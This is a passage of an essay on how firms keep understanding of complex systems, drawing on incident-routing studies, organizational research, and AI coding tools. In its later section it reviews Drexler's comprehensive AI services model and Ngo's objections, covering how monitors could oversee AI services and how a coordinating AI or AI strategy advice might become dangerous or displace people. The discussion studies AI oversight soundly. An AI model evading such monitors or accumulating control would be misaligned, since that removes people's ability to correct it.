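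Misrouted incidents took ten times as long to resolve, on average, as those that went straight to the responsible team. Misrouting can't account for all of this, because difficult incidents are likely to be both slow to resolve and easy to misroute. Gao and colleagues also measured how long misrouted incidents spent with other teams, and found that sending them directly to the networking team would have cut the total time by more than half in only 20% of cases.

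Gao and colleagues studied the records of 200 incidents to find out why incidents went to the wrong teams. In 122, at least one team had joined the investigation unnecessarily because its component could plausibly have been the cause. For example, when a customer can't connect to a database, the database team usually hears first. If its engineers find the database working normally, they have to consider the network, the load balancers that spread traffic among servers, and several other systems that they may know little about.

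More teams tended to become involved in an incident when none of them was responsible for it. In one case, a customer could not connect to a shared folder. Nobody at Microsoft could see the customer's equipment, so engineers had to rule out the storage system, the network, the load balancer and Microsoft's firewalls before discovering that the customer had set up its own firewall incorrectly. Customers' mistakes or excessive workloads caused 28 of the 200 incidents, including this one.

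In an earlier study, *An Empirical Investigation of Incident Triage for Online Service Systems*, Chen, He and colleagues (2019) counted how often engineers had to reassign incident reports to another team across 20 Microsoft services. The share of reports reassigned ranged from 4.11% to 91.58%. The median was about 10%, but five services had rates above 40%. On average, reassignment made reports take about ten times as long to reach the right team. The reports involved more than 20,000 teams, so even an experienced engineer could know only a small fraction of them.

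The rates also varied with the severity of the incident.

| Severity | Reports reassigned at least once |
|---|---|
| 0 (highest) | 1.39% |
| 1 | 41.42% |
| 2 | 27.82% |
| 3 | 26.25% |
| 4 (lowest) | 14.81% |

Except at the top level, more severe incidents were harder to assign correctly. The top level is probably so different because, as Gao and colleagues explain, all teams help to resolve the most severe incidents. Microsoft therefore doesn't rely on knowing which team to ask in an emergency. Gao and colleagues estimated that perfect routing would shorten medium-severity incidents by 47.4% but high-severity ones by only 0.15%.

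Chen, He and colleagues also tested whether six existing programs for assigning software bugs could route incidents. Depending on the program and the service, the programs picked the right team for 32–71% of reports, but for only 17–52% of the reports that people had initially sent to the wrong team. Those incidents were evidently difficult in themselves, so a program that does well on average may be least useful for the incidents people most need help with.

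### Newer ways to find the right person

More recent results are better, though most come from the people who built the tools. Microsoft began using AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, to decide whether an incident belongs to a particular team. In *Optimizing incident management with AIOps using the Triangle System*, Microsoft Azure reported 90% accuracy for the six teams that had the agents by January 2025. One of these teams cut its time to mitigate incidents by 38%. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes a system that drafts reports of mobile app crashes and sends about 85% of them to the right team at the first attempt. Drafting each report takes about eight minutes, down from roughly four hours when people did it.

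*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's generative AI services with its other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the AI services and 13.7% in the others, and engineers had to reassign many of these reports. The AI incidents also took about 70% longer to mitigate. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so some of the gap may close as engineers write better monitors for them.

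Even a correct list of teams may not lead to a person who knows the answer. Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) looked for the owners of 100 cloud resources, such as servers and databases, at one organization in *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*. The organization did not use the standard labels that name an owner, so an engineer might, for example, have to follow a label on a server to a group of resources, then to the code that created them, then to the people who changed that code, and finally to one who still worked there.

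Their system uses AI agents to follow these trails. It found 92.1% of the people and teams connected with the resources, weighted by the strength of their connection, while a general-purpose AI agent with no preparation found 54.8%. But Gilat and colleagues, who work for a security company, had no complete list of the true owners. They checked both systems against a pool of the candidates that either had found, so an owner whom both missed did not lower either score. And someone who changed a server's code years ago may no longer remember why.

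Studies of routing also assume that there is a right team for each incident. If a customer of the shop complains about paying twice, invoicing will probably get the complaint first and pass it to shipping. The records would show one reassignment, but not that both teams had correctly found nothing wrong with their own service.

### Nobody understood the telephone network either

Bucciarelli's telephone example is a good reason to doubt that any of this matters much. In *Nobody knows how the whole system works*, Hochstein quotes Bucciarelli's account of hearing a sociologist complain that fewer than 20% of Americans knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli wondered whether he knew himself. He could picture a voice making a diaphragm vibrate, but he also wondered whether the sociologist knew how the network routed long-distance calls, suppressed echoes or used a satellite, how competing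 companies shared the same lines, or what role regulation played. He concluded by asking, "Does anyone know how their telephone works?"

Presumably nobody did, yet people relied on the telephone every day. If a network that large could work without anyone understanding all of it, perhaps understanding the whole is the wrong standard. One reader of Hochstein's post argued that people only need to know how the other parts "promise" to work, and whom to tell when one fails to work that way. This is a fair description of how most technology works, and it fits the evidence from Microsoft, where engineers resolve incidents even though nobody could know all 20,000 teams.

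Another reader, who had worked on the DMS-100 digital telephone switch in 1977, told a story that complicates the example. The programmers hoped to handle a century of telephone engineering with neat layers of software, but failed because the signals between old and new equipment had many special cases. Their company lent them a veteran engineer called George. All day, programmers went to his office, described one device signaling to another, and asked what would happen next. George thought about it or checked his binders, then told them.

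This is one engineer's recollection decades later, but it suggests that the telephone network depended on more than promises. George didn't need to understand satellites or corporate finance, but he knew how particular pieces of equipment behaved together, which the programmers could not have learned by studying each piece separately. Nobody had to understand the whole network, but the people who extended it needed somebody who knew about the connections.

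People like George also had time to learn the network because its equipment changed slowly. The same programmer had to connect the new switch to a switchboard from 1894, because telephone companies disliked retiring equipment they had already paid off. Knowledge about that switchboard could stay useful for a whole career. Services at Uber turned over much faster, so an engineer who knew as much as George did could soon find much of that knowledge out of date.

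### When partial knowledge is enough

Partial knowledge works best when a fault stays inside one part, or when a part visibly fails to do what other parts depend on. If the shipping service stops responding, the order processing team immediately sees this and knows whom to call. It also helps if mistakes are easy to reverse, because teams can then undo a change first and work out what went wrong later.

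Partial knowledge is much less reliable when every part meets its own team's standard, as in the shop's double charge. It also fails when people can't see the part they need to understand, because it belongs to another firm or because the fault has disabled their monitoring. And it gives little protection when many services share one part, because an engineer who understands one service perfectly may still be unable to keep it running when the shared part fails. *From Observability Data to Diagnosis* (2025) reports that on June 12, 2025, a faulty change to Google Cloud's quota controls, which limit how much of a service customers can use, disrupted more than 80 services and caused an outage of nearly eight hours.

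Some failures may be unpredictable even to a group that knows every part. *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, distinguishes two kinds of complexity. Epistemic complexity comes from missing knowledge. The connections between parts are fairly stable, and people could understand them in principle, but there are too many to learn. Inherent complexity comes from relationships that keep changing as the parts react to each other and to their surroundings, so nobody can predict how the whole will behave by studying the parts.

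The shop's double charge is an epistemic problem, because anyone who read the code for splitting orders together with the code for billing parcels could have predicted it. *Large-Scale Complex IT Systems* illustrates inherent complexity with the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes and then recovered most of the loss within minutes. An unusually urgent sale of futures contracts worth $4.1 billion had set off a chain of reactions among automatic trading programs. The article attributes the crash to these interactions and not to a software bug.

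Inherent complexity is a matter of degree, so a simulation of how trading programs react to each other might have given some warning. But nobody was in charge of the whole market's software, and it was nobody's job to build one. The shop's two teams work for the same company and can agree on what counts as an order, whereas the trading firms were competitors that kept their programs secret and could change them without telling each other.

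## How can an organization keep knowledge of the whole?

The shop's shipping and invoicing teams could settle what counts as an order in one conversation, but somebody would first have to notice that their definitions differ. Noticing this takes architectural knowledge, which is knowledge of how the parts work together rather than of any one part. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) explains how a firm's architectural knowledge can go out of date while its engineers get better at every part.

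### How firms forget why the parts fit

Henderson and Clark use the example of a company that makes ceiling fans. Its engineers need to understand the components, such as the motor, blade and housing, and how they affect each other. When a type of product is new, engineers have to think about both. Early carmakers tried gasoline, electric and steam engines, and tillers as well as steering wheels, so they kept having to work out how the parts would fit together. Once most firms settle on one design, engineers stop reconsidering how the parts fit together and compete by improving the parts.

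The firm's architectural knowledge then survives mainly in habits, which Henderson and Clark sort into three kinds:

- Communication channels. The motor and blade groups report to the same supervisor and meet every week, because people once learned that motors and blades affect each other.
- Information filters. The people who design the fan's controls ask about the motor's torque and power and ignore what it is made of.
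- Problem-solving strategies. An engineer who wants a quieter fan looks first at how the motor and the housing interact.

These habits save time because people can follow them without knowing the reasons for them, but eventually there may be nobody left who knows the reasons. In the 1970s, engineers at one carmaker used their traditional methods to design a hood in a new steel that allowed thinner, lighter panels. In tests, the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. The engineers found that the old methods worked well with the old steel, "although no one knew quite why".

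Habits become a handicap when the links between parts change but the parts do not. Henderson and Clark call this kind of change an architectural innovation. Suppose the ceiling-fan company starts making portable fans. These still need a motor, a blade and controls, so its engineers may believe they already understand the product. But a portable fan has new interactions, such as the one between the blade's performance and the housing's weight. The motor and blade groups will keep meeting every week, and they may not discover that they are discussing the wrong things until the fan fails. A move to central air conditioning would be a much bigger change, but the company would see immediately that it needed new expertise.

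### Why leading firms dismissed a better machine

Henderson and Clark explored this idea in a two-year study of companies that made photolithographic aligners. An aligner positions a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shines light through the mask to print part of a circuit. They collected costs and sales for every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than 100 people.

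The industry went through four architectural innovations. The basic optical technology stayed much the same throughout, yet a different firm led each generation.

| Generation of aligner | Leading firm | Its share of sales | Previous leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt | 44% | |
| Proximity | Canon | 67% | none listed |
| Scanning projection | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA | 55% | 10% |
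| Second-generation stepper | Nikon | 70% | 12% |

The shares are of all sales up to 1986, when the second-generation steppers were still new.

Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. These machines hold the mask against the wafer, which can damage the mask or contaminate the wafer. A proximity aligner avoids this by holding the mask slightly above the wafer. Both machines have a mechanism that sets the gap between mask and wafer. Its accuracy hardly matters in a contact aligner, because the mask and wafer touch while the light is on. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism must hold the mask at exactly the right height and parallel to the wafer. How well it does this depends as much on its connections to the other components as on its own design.

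Kasper sold the first contact aligner that could also work in proximity mode. Its engineers treated the new machine as a routine extension of the product line and changed the gap mechanism only slightly. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed many of the problems on wafer-processing errors, which it believed had caused most problems with its contact aligners. Then Canon introduced a much better proximity aligner. A team at Kasper judged it by the standards they used for contact aligners and called it "merely a copy" of their own. The team overlooked the redesigned gap mechanism because they did not think it was important. Kasper's sales declined steadily until the company left the industry in 1981.

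These capable engineers had reduced the smallest pattern their contact aligners could print from 15 microns to five between 1968 and 1973. GCA's engineers were capable too, and at first they also called Nikon's machine a copy. Even after GCA recognized the threat from Nikon, it struggled to respond. It had grouped its engineers by component, and its departments communicated in ways that matched the older machine's design. The engineers could improve each component, but they had great difficulty understanding how Nikon had integrated the optics with the rest of the aligner, and few of them had the job of finding out.

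Other things also went wrong at these firms. Kasper, for example, had trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and changed its top managers several times. Henderson and Clark conducted their interviews in 1987 and 1988, when people already knew which firms had succeeded, and they chose the industry partly because it had several examples of what they were looking for. Their study is good evidence that skilled engineers can overlook a change in how parts fit together, but it doesn't show how common this is.

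Colfer and Baldwin found the same problem, which they call the mirroring trap, in five of the studies they reviewed, including this one. A firm that has organized its people to match its current product may be unable to see a better way to arrange the parts. In one of the five studies, airlines had to ground two fleets of aircraft because of design flaws, which the researchers traced to a reliance on ties formed around an earlier design.

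### Knowing about more than you build

One way to avoid the trap is partial mirroring, in which teams or firms know about more of the system than they build. The best-known case is aircraft engines. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) examined how engine control systems developed and argued that a firm that decides to buy a part from a supplier must still decide whether to keep its own knowledge of that part. An engine maker that keeps this knowledge can specify the controls it wants, test the ones it receives and judge how a change in them will affect the rest of the engine.

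Brusoni and colleagues give two reasons for paying for this extra knowledge. Parts of a complex product affect each other in unpredictable ways, and the technologies behind them advance at different speeds. Brusoni (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, illustrates the second with laptops, whose processors had improved enormously while their batteries barely lasted a transatlantic flight. A laptop maker that bought both parts and understood neither would struggle to judge whether it needed a faster processor or one that used less power.

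Brusoni also retells the story of Fujitsu, which made hard disk drives. While drives had standard interfaces between their parts, Fujitsu relied heavily on outside suppliers, as its competitors did, but it kept doing its own research on components, materials and the whole drive. Then a new component, the magneto-resistive head, made the parts depend on each other much more closely. Fujitsu handled the change better than any of its competitors, several of which no longer knew enough about the whole drive to coordinate the work.

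Colfer and Baldwin's review appears to strongly favor partial mirroring. The table below covers 64 studies of how well firms performed under different arrangements. The findings total 70, presumably because some studies reported more than one.

| Arrangement | Performed well | Performed poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 21 | 6 |
| Partially mirrored | 20 | 0 |
| Unmirrored | 13 | 10 |

A record of 20 successes and no failures is not reliable evidence of how often partial mirroring succeeds. Colfer and Baldwin attribute the record to the choice of firms, since management scholars often look for best practices and so study successful companies. Other firms may have tried partial mirroring and failed without anyone writing about them.

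The ten unmirrored firms that failed had all divided a product into modules before they understood how its parts depended on each other, so their teams were organized around a mistaken view of those dependencies. Colfer and Baldwin contrast two carmakers that tried to hand the design of whole modules to suppliers. Ford moved quickly and failed, while Hyundai moved more slowly and seemed to be succeeding. This suggests that a firm needs knowledge of the whole before it can safely divide the work, as well as afterward.

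Two other studies are consistent with this view but don't test it directly. In *Exploring the Miracle*, Acha, Brusoni and Prencipe used patents to trace knowledge in the aeronautics industry and concluded that the firms that integrate an aircraft's systems must have the broadest knowledge. However, a patent shows only that someone at the firm once had the knowledge, and that person may never have shared it with the engineers who needed it. Leo analyzed data on 173 firms that integrate computer systems and found that those whose customers demanded high performance or reliability stayed more integrated than a modular product would seem to require. These firms may have needed people who could deal with problems that cross module boundaries, but the study measured how the firms were organized, not what their employees knew.

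Partial mirroring uses up some of the attention that modules were supposed to save. Suppose each of the shop's four teams has five people, and each person spends a tenth of their time learning about another team's service. Every week the shop loses the work of two full-time programmers, but it may benefit only when someone prevents a serious mistake. Colfer and Baldwin therefore recommend partial mirroring mainly where technology is changing quickly and products are becoming more complex. When a design is stable, they think ordinary mirroring usually takes less effort and is good enough.

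A team also has to choose which other parts to learn about. In a system of four services, a programmer who works on invoicing can learn about the other three. At a firm with thousands, she can learn about only a few neighboring services, and the next surprise may come from one she doesn't know. Grouping services into domains, as Uber did, leaves fewer units to learn about but hides what happens inside each domain.

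### Letting everyone see and change the design

If nobody can learn the whole system in advance, people may be able to look up what they need as they work. Colfer and Baldwin coined the term "actionable transparency" for one way to do this. A design is transparent if people can easily understand it, and actionable if they can change it themselves. People also need tools for quickly testing what a change does. They can then coordinate through the design itself, with much less need for meetings or a shared boss.

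In the programming contests that Ned Gulley described, competitors could read, copy and improve each other's entries. They had no agreement to cooperate and mostly made quick, small changes. The winning entry was the "tangled effort of dozens of people". This resembles the stigmergy of open-source developers, who coordinate by responding to changes in the shared code.

In the shop, the shipping team could read the invoicing service's code and run a trial order through both services before releasing its change. If the trial order was large enough to need two parcels, the test would produce two bills, and the team could fix the problem that afternoon. But someone would still have to think to test a large order and check the bills as well as the parcels.

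The evidence is mostly about whether people can produce good work together, not whether they understand the result. Dozens of contestants can each improve a program by a few lines without any of them being able to explain the whole program. That matters little in a contest, where nobody has to maintain the winning entry for ten years, but it matters more for a shop that has to keep taking orders.

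Transparency has other drawbacks. If anyone can change a service, the team that owns it may find code it didn't write and doesn't understand, as happened at Uber. Competing firms will rarely agree to share their designs, because sharing code that anyone can copy effectively means giving up property rights in it. Colfer and Baldwin also point out that physical products are harder to change and test than software, although simulations and 3D printing help. For example, an engineer can test ordering software in seconds by running a trial order, but can't rebuild a jet engine just to test an idea.

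### Making the whole somebody's job

A firm can instead pay a few people to understand how the parts fit together. An architect decides how to divide the system and what each team may assume about the other teams' parts. An integrator makes sure the finished parts, which often come from different teams or companies, work together. An incident lead takes charge during a failure, brings in people from the affected teams and keeps track of what they learn.

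The evidence is best for integrators. Nine of the 20 successful cases of partial mirroring in Colfer and Baldwin's review involved system integration, which required those firms or teams to coordinate across module boundaries. The selection problem applies to these cases too. In open-source projects, people often take on a similar role without being appointed. Most contributors make small changes in one place, while a small core group looks after the larger components and the system as a whole. Members of this group work all over the code and talk to each other often enough to develop a shared view of the system's direction.

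Henderson and Clark's study suggests why a firm might need to deliberately create jobs for people who understand how components interact. GCA had experts on every component but few people responsible for the interactions that made Nikon's machine better. Henderson and Clark think engineers naturally learn about components because that is how they make progress while the design is stable. To learn about new interactions, a firm may need explicit attention from managers and possibly people with different skills.

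Integrators can still miss things. Pratt & Whitney had six integration teams on the PW4098 engine, but the program suffered two major setbacks from interfaces that component teams had overlooked. Integrators may depend on the component teams to tell them which interfaces matter. Relying on integrators also concentrates knowledge in people who may leave. George, the engineer who answered questions about telephone signals all day, was extremely useful to the programmers, but his company would have been in trouble without him.

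Central roles can also become too slow. In another Surfing Complexity post, Hochstein explains that when a company tries to coordinate everything from the top, the people there receive a filtered version of the facts, which may have changed by the time they send instructions back down. An architect who has to approve every interface between 50 services would have the same problem. She would probably do more good by looking for the few interfaces where two teams have made different assumptions.

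The evidence cited here for incident leads is engineers' testimony. Hochstein argues that responders must piece together a picture of the whole system, which is a good reason to put someone in charge of that work, but he doesn't compare companies that have incident leads with companies that don't. A lead starts work only after something has failed, so the role helps people find the cause of a fault but does little to prevent faults unless the lead has time afterward to tell the architects and teams what the incident revealed.

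### Sharing shifts, reviews and people

The remaining approach is to move knowledge between teams as part of ordinary work. Hochstein explains that this is hard to do by publishing more information, because if a company sends everyone everything, people will spend all their time reading. The hard part is getting the right facts to the people who need them. He draws on his own experience at a large company and offers no measurements.

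Three practices can help, each in a different way:

| Practice | What people do | What they can learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint on-call duty | Engineers from several teams take turns answering alarms for all their services | How a fault in one service appears in another | The first person to respond may know little about the service that failed |
| Incident reviews | The people involved in a failure meet to work out what happened | Which assumptions conflicted | Time away from other work, often soon after an exhausting night |
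| Rotation | An engineer spends some months in another team | How that team thinks, and whom to ask later | Slower work while the engineer learns, and possible mistakes |

If teams shared on-call duty, a shipping engineer would have a reason to learn how invoicing works, because she might have to deal with its failures at 3 a.m. She would also see the customer complaints that her own team normally forwards to other teams. But the person who wrote a service can usually repair it faster than an engineer from another team, so a firm might reasonably keep someone from the owning team on call as well. That would preserve much of the learning but put two people on call instead of one.

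Incident reviews could give divided teams the knowledge they lack. If shipping and invoicing review the double charge together, each will hear how the other counts orders, but if they hold separate reviews, both may conclude that their own service worked correctly. The engineers at the STELLA workshop learned much by comparing failures in detail, but companies' ordinary reviews are narrower, so a firm may gain little from just scheduling the meetings. The evidence is again testimony from people who study and attend such reviews, and it doesn't show how much a review reduces later failures.

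When engineers rotate between teams, they take their knowledge with them. An engineer who joins invoicing after a year in shipping may notice immediately that the two teams mean different things by "order", and she knows which former colleagues can answer questions about shipping. However, in the research on Windows, files changed by many people with little experience of them had more failures. Those people were not necessarily on rotation, but the finding is a reason to let newcomers read, test and work with an experienced partner before they change much code alone. The engineer's knowledge of shipping will also become less accurate the longer she is away.

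Car manufacturing provides firmer examples of routine exchange, though they involve companies rather than software teams. Chrysler once asked a supplier to develop windshield wipers for the Jeep Cherokee from a written specification of the interfaces. The supplier misunderstood parts of it, the design failed and the two firms had to start again. On the second attempt, their engineers met face to face and telephoned each other daily, and the design succeeded. Toyota, Honda and Nissan went further and set up programs to teach suppliers the methods they used themselves. They also agreed on how to share the financial gains, so suppliers had a reason to take part.

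Colfer and Baldwin report these as successful cases, and the second wiper design might have gone better anyway because the engineers had learned from the first. Still, the Chrysler case shows that a document can look complete to the people who wrote it and leave out what its readers need. Daily calls gave the supplier a chance to reveal a misunderstanding before building it into a part. Henderson and Clark suspected that firms were adopting cross-functional teams because they sensed the danger of leaving architectural knowledge in habits that nobody discusses.

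### AI coding tools

AI coding tools could make knowledge of the whole easier to recover. The engineers Sean Goedecke describes often have to read code to find out how their company's own product behaves. A tool that can read several teams' code should shorten that search. Before the shipping team starts splitting large orders, it could ask the tool which other services use its parcel records and what each one assumes about them. The team could get an answer even if the engineer who wrote the billing rules had left the company.

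The code limits what such a tool can find. It may show that invoicing sends one bill per parcel, but not why someone chose that rule or whether anyone still wants it. If the rule sits in an outside supplier's private program, the tool may not be able to read it. Someone also has to recognize a wrong answer, and a team that asks because it knows nothing about invoicing is unlikely to. A firm could have the tool check every proposed change against all its other services, which would help with connections that nobody suspects. But if most of the warnings were false, engineers would soon stop reading them.

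The same tools can also write code, which may reduce understanding. A programmer who writes the rule for splitting orders has a chance to consider what will happen to the bill. If a tool writes the rule and she approves it because the tests pass, nobody may have considered that. Such code worries Simon Wardley. Henderson and Clark's carmaker had design methods that worked for reasons its engineers had forgotten. A team that accepts code it has never understood is in that position from the first day, and no former colleague can explain the code.

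How well programmers understand the code presumably depends on how they use the tools. They may come to understand it well if they ask for an explanation, question it and follow a sample order through the code, but if they only run the tests, they learn only whether the tests pass. A team could ask each programmer to explain a change to a colleague before releasing it, though this would use up some of the time the tools had saved.

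AI-written code also makes the record of who changed each file a less reliable guide to who understands it. The record was never perfect, but people who wrote difficult code usually understood it at the time. If a tool wrote the code, an engineer who traces a failing server to the last person who changed its program may find someone who approved the change without understanding how it worked.

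## Would dividing AI into services spread understanding of it?

A firm that struggles to understand AI-written code may struggle even more to understand the AI. One possible remedy is to divide the AI as firms divide software, into many narrow systems, each understood by its own team. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a model of advanced AI that would allow this, called comprehensive AI services. In this model, many bounded services together do everything that other writers expected of one general agent.

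### What Drexler proposed

Those writers mostly imagined a single system that could learn any task, improve itself and pursue goals in the wider world. Drexler thought people had little practical reason to build one, because they want services from AI, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. One of his main examples is a language translation system, which takes in text, returns text and stops. Knowing a lot of history, psychology and chemistry might help it translate better. But if its developers optimized it for quality and efficiency, it would use that knowledge only to translate.

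In this model, general ability comes from services that develop other services. When someone wants a new service, development services help interpret the request, suggest designs, and build and test the result. The new service doesn't keep developing itself while it works, so each released version can stay fixed, and developers can test it thoroughly beforehand. They can also gather experience from many copies, as makers of self-driving cars do, and use it to train the next version.

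Drexler expected the inside of each service to stay opaque, because deep learning encodes information in numbers that people often can't interpret. But he thought people could know what a service is for, what information it has received and which other services it uses. For example, a system that organizes food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it started using one that helps to synthesize neurotoxins, a monitor could raise an alarm without decoding the system's internal numbers.

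He distinguished three ways people can be involved in AI research and development. They can participate by working inside the process, which may slow it down. They can guide it by setting goals and assessing results. Or they can monitor it, watching things like information flows and new capabilities so that they can step in. He thought basic research on AI methods could run very fast with only guidance and monitoring, while many applications that affect the world would need extensive human involvement. He also wanted AI systems to criticize each other's plans and warn people about problems. This kind of oversight requires less knowledge than explaining a system, since a monitor can stop a service without knowing why it went wrong.

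Drexler was mainly concerned with safety, and he divided AI by task, not by department. He observed that breaking functions into smaller ones has been essential to making software comprehensible, but he didn't argue that more people would understand the AI as a result.

### Would anyone build AI this way?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times and published his objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he thought the rest of the model faced a dilemma, because a powerful service is hard to make safe by itself and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

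Part of his argument is that many tasks don't divide cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass them to another that wrote the comments. He didn't deny that advanced AI might have modules, but he objected to requiring modules whose jobs and messages people can understand, because systems that learn their own internal structure already perform better. He wrote that "we aren't smart enough to understand how the best cognitive structures or representations work".

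Drexler argues that training a single system from start to finish works well on a narrow task, but that a general system has many unrelated tasks. Even driving benefits from separately trained parts. A system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, but a model of human behavior can learn about this from playgrounds. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to have parts, but it doesn't give developers a reason to make the messages between them readable. Drexler allows that distinct parts may be deeply integrated in their internal representations. A firm that wants readable messages may therefore have to require them and accept some loss of performance.

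Ngo also expected many services to need the same abilities, which would make it more efficient to merge them. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after the report, similarly objects that Drexler neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The post's author took the report to describe developers training a new model from scratch for each task, but allows that Drexler may not have meant this. The report itself describes developers building new systems partly from components they already have. The post also credits Drexler with predicting millions of AIs instead of one unified system, and concludes that his model needs only an update. In his own review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that the abstract model fits reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways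 he had not anticipated. These judgments are compatible, because a company can sell a hundred separate AI services that all run on the same model.

Two more of Ngo's objections concern the people who would otherwise understand the whole system. He thought companies would remove people from the process to save time. He also argued that if a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, her company has no reason to keep her, and its services may end up as one system with a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. However, Drexler argues in his report that firms have little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, because speed matters less for these than for tactical ones and people can evaluate the advice. Even so, an executive who only approves advice will probably learn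 less about the business than one who works out the strategy herself.

Ngo also worried about the service that coordinates the others. To combine services for new tasks, it would need to know a lot about the world and be able to carry out long plans, so it might be as dangerous as the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded services too, so they still disagree about whether such a coordinator could compete. If an AI coordinator does the work of human architects and integrators, people lose a reason to learn how the parts fit together.

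### Twenty services have 190 pairs

Suppose the online shop uses 20 AI services, each with one owner. The best argument for this arrangement is that each service is easier to understand than a single AI system that does all 20 jobs. The single system is hard to test thoroughly because nobody can list everything it might do. The owner of a service that only handles returns can run a thousand old returns through it, compare its decisions with those of experienced staff, and learn which kinds it gets wrong. If the service sends other services messages such as "approve an $80 refund for this jacket", anyone in the shop can read them and check them against the order. Each owner would know one service well, while the team behind a single system might know only a little about each of its jobs.

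The owner of an AI service would still know less about it than the owner of an ordinary service can. When a billing program produces a wrong bill, an engineer can usually find the rule that caused it. The owner of an AI service that handles returns can find out which requests it mishandles, but perhaps not why.

There are also many more possible interactions than owners. Twenty services make

$$\frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190$$

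pairs, or between nine and ten for each owner. If every owner studied how her service affects two others, together they would cover at most 40 pairs, or 21%. Most of the 190 may never matter, but the owners can't identify the ones that do without looking. A 21st service would add one owner and 20 pairs. The count also leaves out problems that need three services to occur, and there are 1,140 sets of three.

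Drexler expected perverse interactions among services to be "a routine occurrence", and thought researchers would learn from experience which designs to avoid. Such learning is plausible if the services stay the same long enough for people to study them. But his model also includes services that build new services, with no obvious limit on how quickly they do so.

If the shop adds five services a month, after a year it will have 80 services and 3,160 pairs. That is four times as many owners as before and almost 17 times as many pairs. If an owner takes three months to learn a new service, about 15 services at any time will have owners who are still learning them. Developers could reduce the burden by reusing components that people already know, as Drexler recommends, or by having AI systems study the interactions and report on them. As with AI coding tools, someone would have to recognize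 when a report was wrong.

### A refund that goes wrong

The following example involves four of the shop's services. A customer returns an $80 jacket, and the shop pays her twice.

| Service | Its specification | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Approve a refund of the price when an item comes back undamaged | Approved $80 |
| Payments | Send approved refunds to the customer's card, and report "pending" until the bank confirms | Sent $80 on Monday and reported "pending" for seven days |
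| Customer care | If a refund is still incomplete after five days, issue store credit for the amount owed | Saw "pending" on Saturday and issued $80 in credit |
| Audit | Check that no card refund exceeds the price of the item | Compared $80 with $80 and approved it |

The customer now has $160 for an $80 jacket. All four services met their specifications and would pass their owners' tests. The messages between them were true and easy to read. But the payments team used "pending" to mean that money was on its way, while the customer care team wrote its rule as if "pending" meant the money might never arrive.

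The specifications were bad, because the shop obviously never wanted to pay twice. They lacked a requirement that card refunds and store credit together must not exceed the price. This rule is easy to add once someone thinks of it, but it concerns several services, so none of the four owners had a clear reason to write it down.

Ordinary software could make the same mistake, as in the shop's double charge. How the firm divided an AI system partly determines whether people can find and fix the mistake there. People use the term "multi-agent" for at least three arrangements: services from different teams or firms, one model playing many roles, and agents that choose their partners while running.

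### Services from different teams or firms

If different teams in the shop build the four services, the shop is close to the situation Conway described. Each service has an owner who chose its design and can change it. The dependencies between services usually stay the same from week to week, so the owners of payments and customer care know to talk to each other. The shop can also ask an integrator to send a test return through all four services and count the money at the end.

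This becomes harder when the services come from different firms. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) discuss an AI agent that hands parts of a user's request to agents from outside software providers. The user's agent can then be simpler, because it doesn't have to understand each provider's tools. But providers may deliberately share as little information as they can, and their agents may follow different safety standards. The user sees the behavior of individual agents only partly or indirectly. Xian and colleagues add that providers' design decisions determine who is accountable and legally liable when a system fails. People often appreciate this less at first than they do performance.

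If an outside firm ran the shop's payments service, the firm's manual might define "pending" without mentioning that confirmations can take seven days. The firm could also replace the model behind the service without changing the interface, and the shop's staff might notice only when refunds began to work differently.

Drexler wanted independent systems to check each other's work. Outside firms do help with this, because services from separate developers are less likely to have the same weaknesses. An audit service from another firm might flag the store credit even if the shop's own services all accepted it.

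Copying an organization's existing divisions may not make an AI system easier to understand either. Xian and colleagues compare two ways to build medical AI from several agents. In one, the agents imitate medical specialties and the system combines their opinions, while in the other, each agent handles a few steps of a standard workflow. The specialty design makes it easier to choose the right experts for a case and have them debate it, but the workflow design is easier to check for faults step by step because decisions follow a predictable path. A hospital that matched its agents to its departments might therefore give each agent an obvious owner but make the system's diagnoses harder to trace.

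### One model in many roles

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents organized like a company. Agents with titles such as chief executive and chief technology officer plan the work. A drafter writes an answer, a reviewer looks for errors, and a specialist helps with hard parts. Two more officers prepare the final answer and check its format. Each test used one of three language models for every agent, so the reviewer and the drafter were the same model with different instructions.

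Dividing the roles doesn't divide the model. Suppose one role drafts replies to the shop's customers and gets 10% of them wrong, and another role reviews the drafts. If the reviewer misses a share $m$ of the drafter's errors, the share of replies that go out wrong is

$$0.10 \times m.$$

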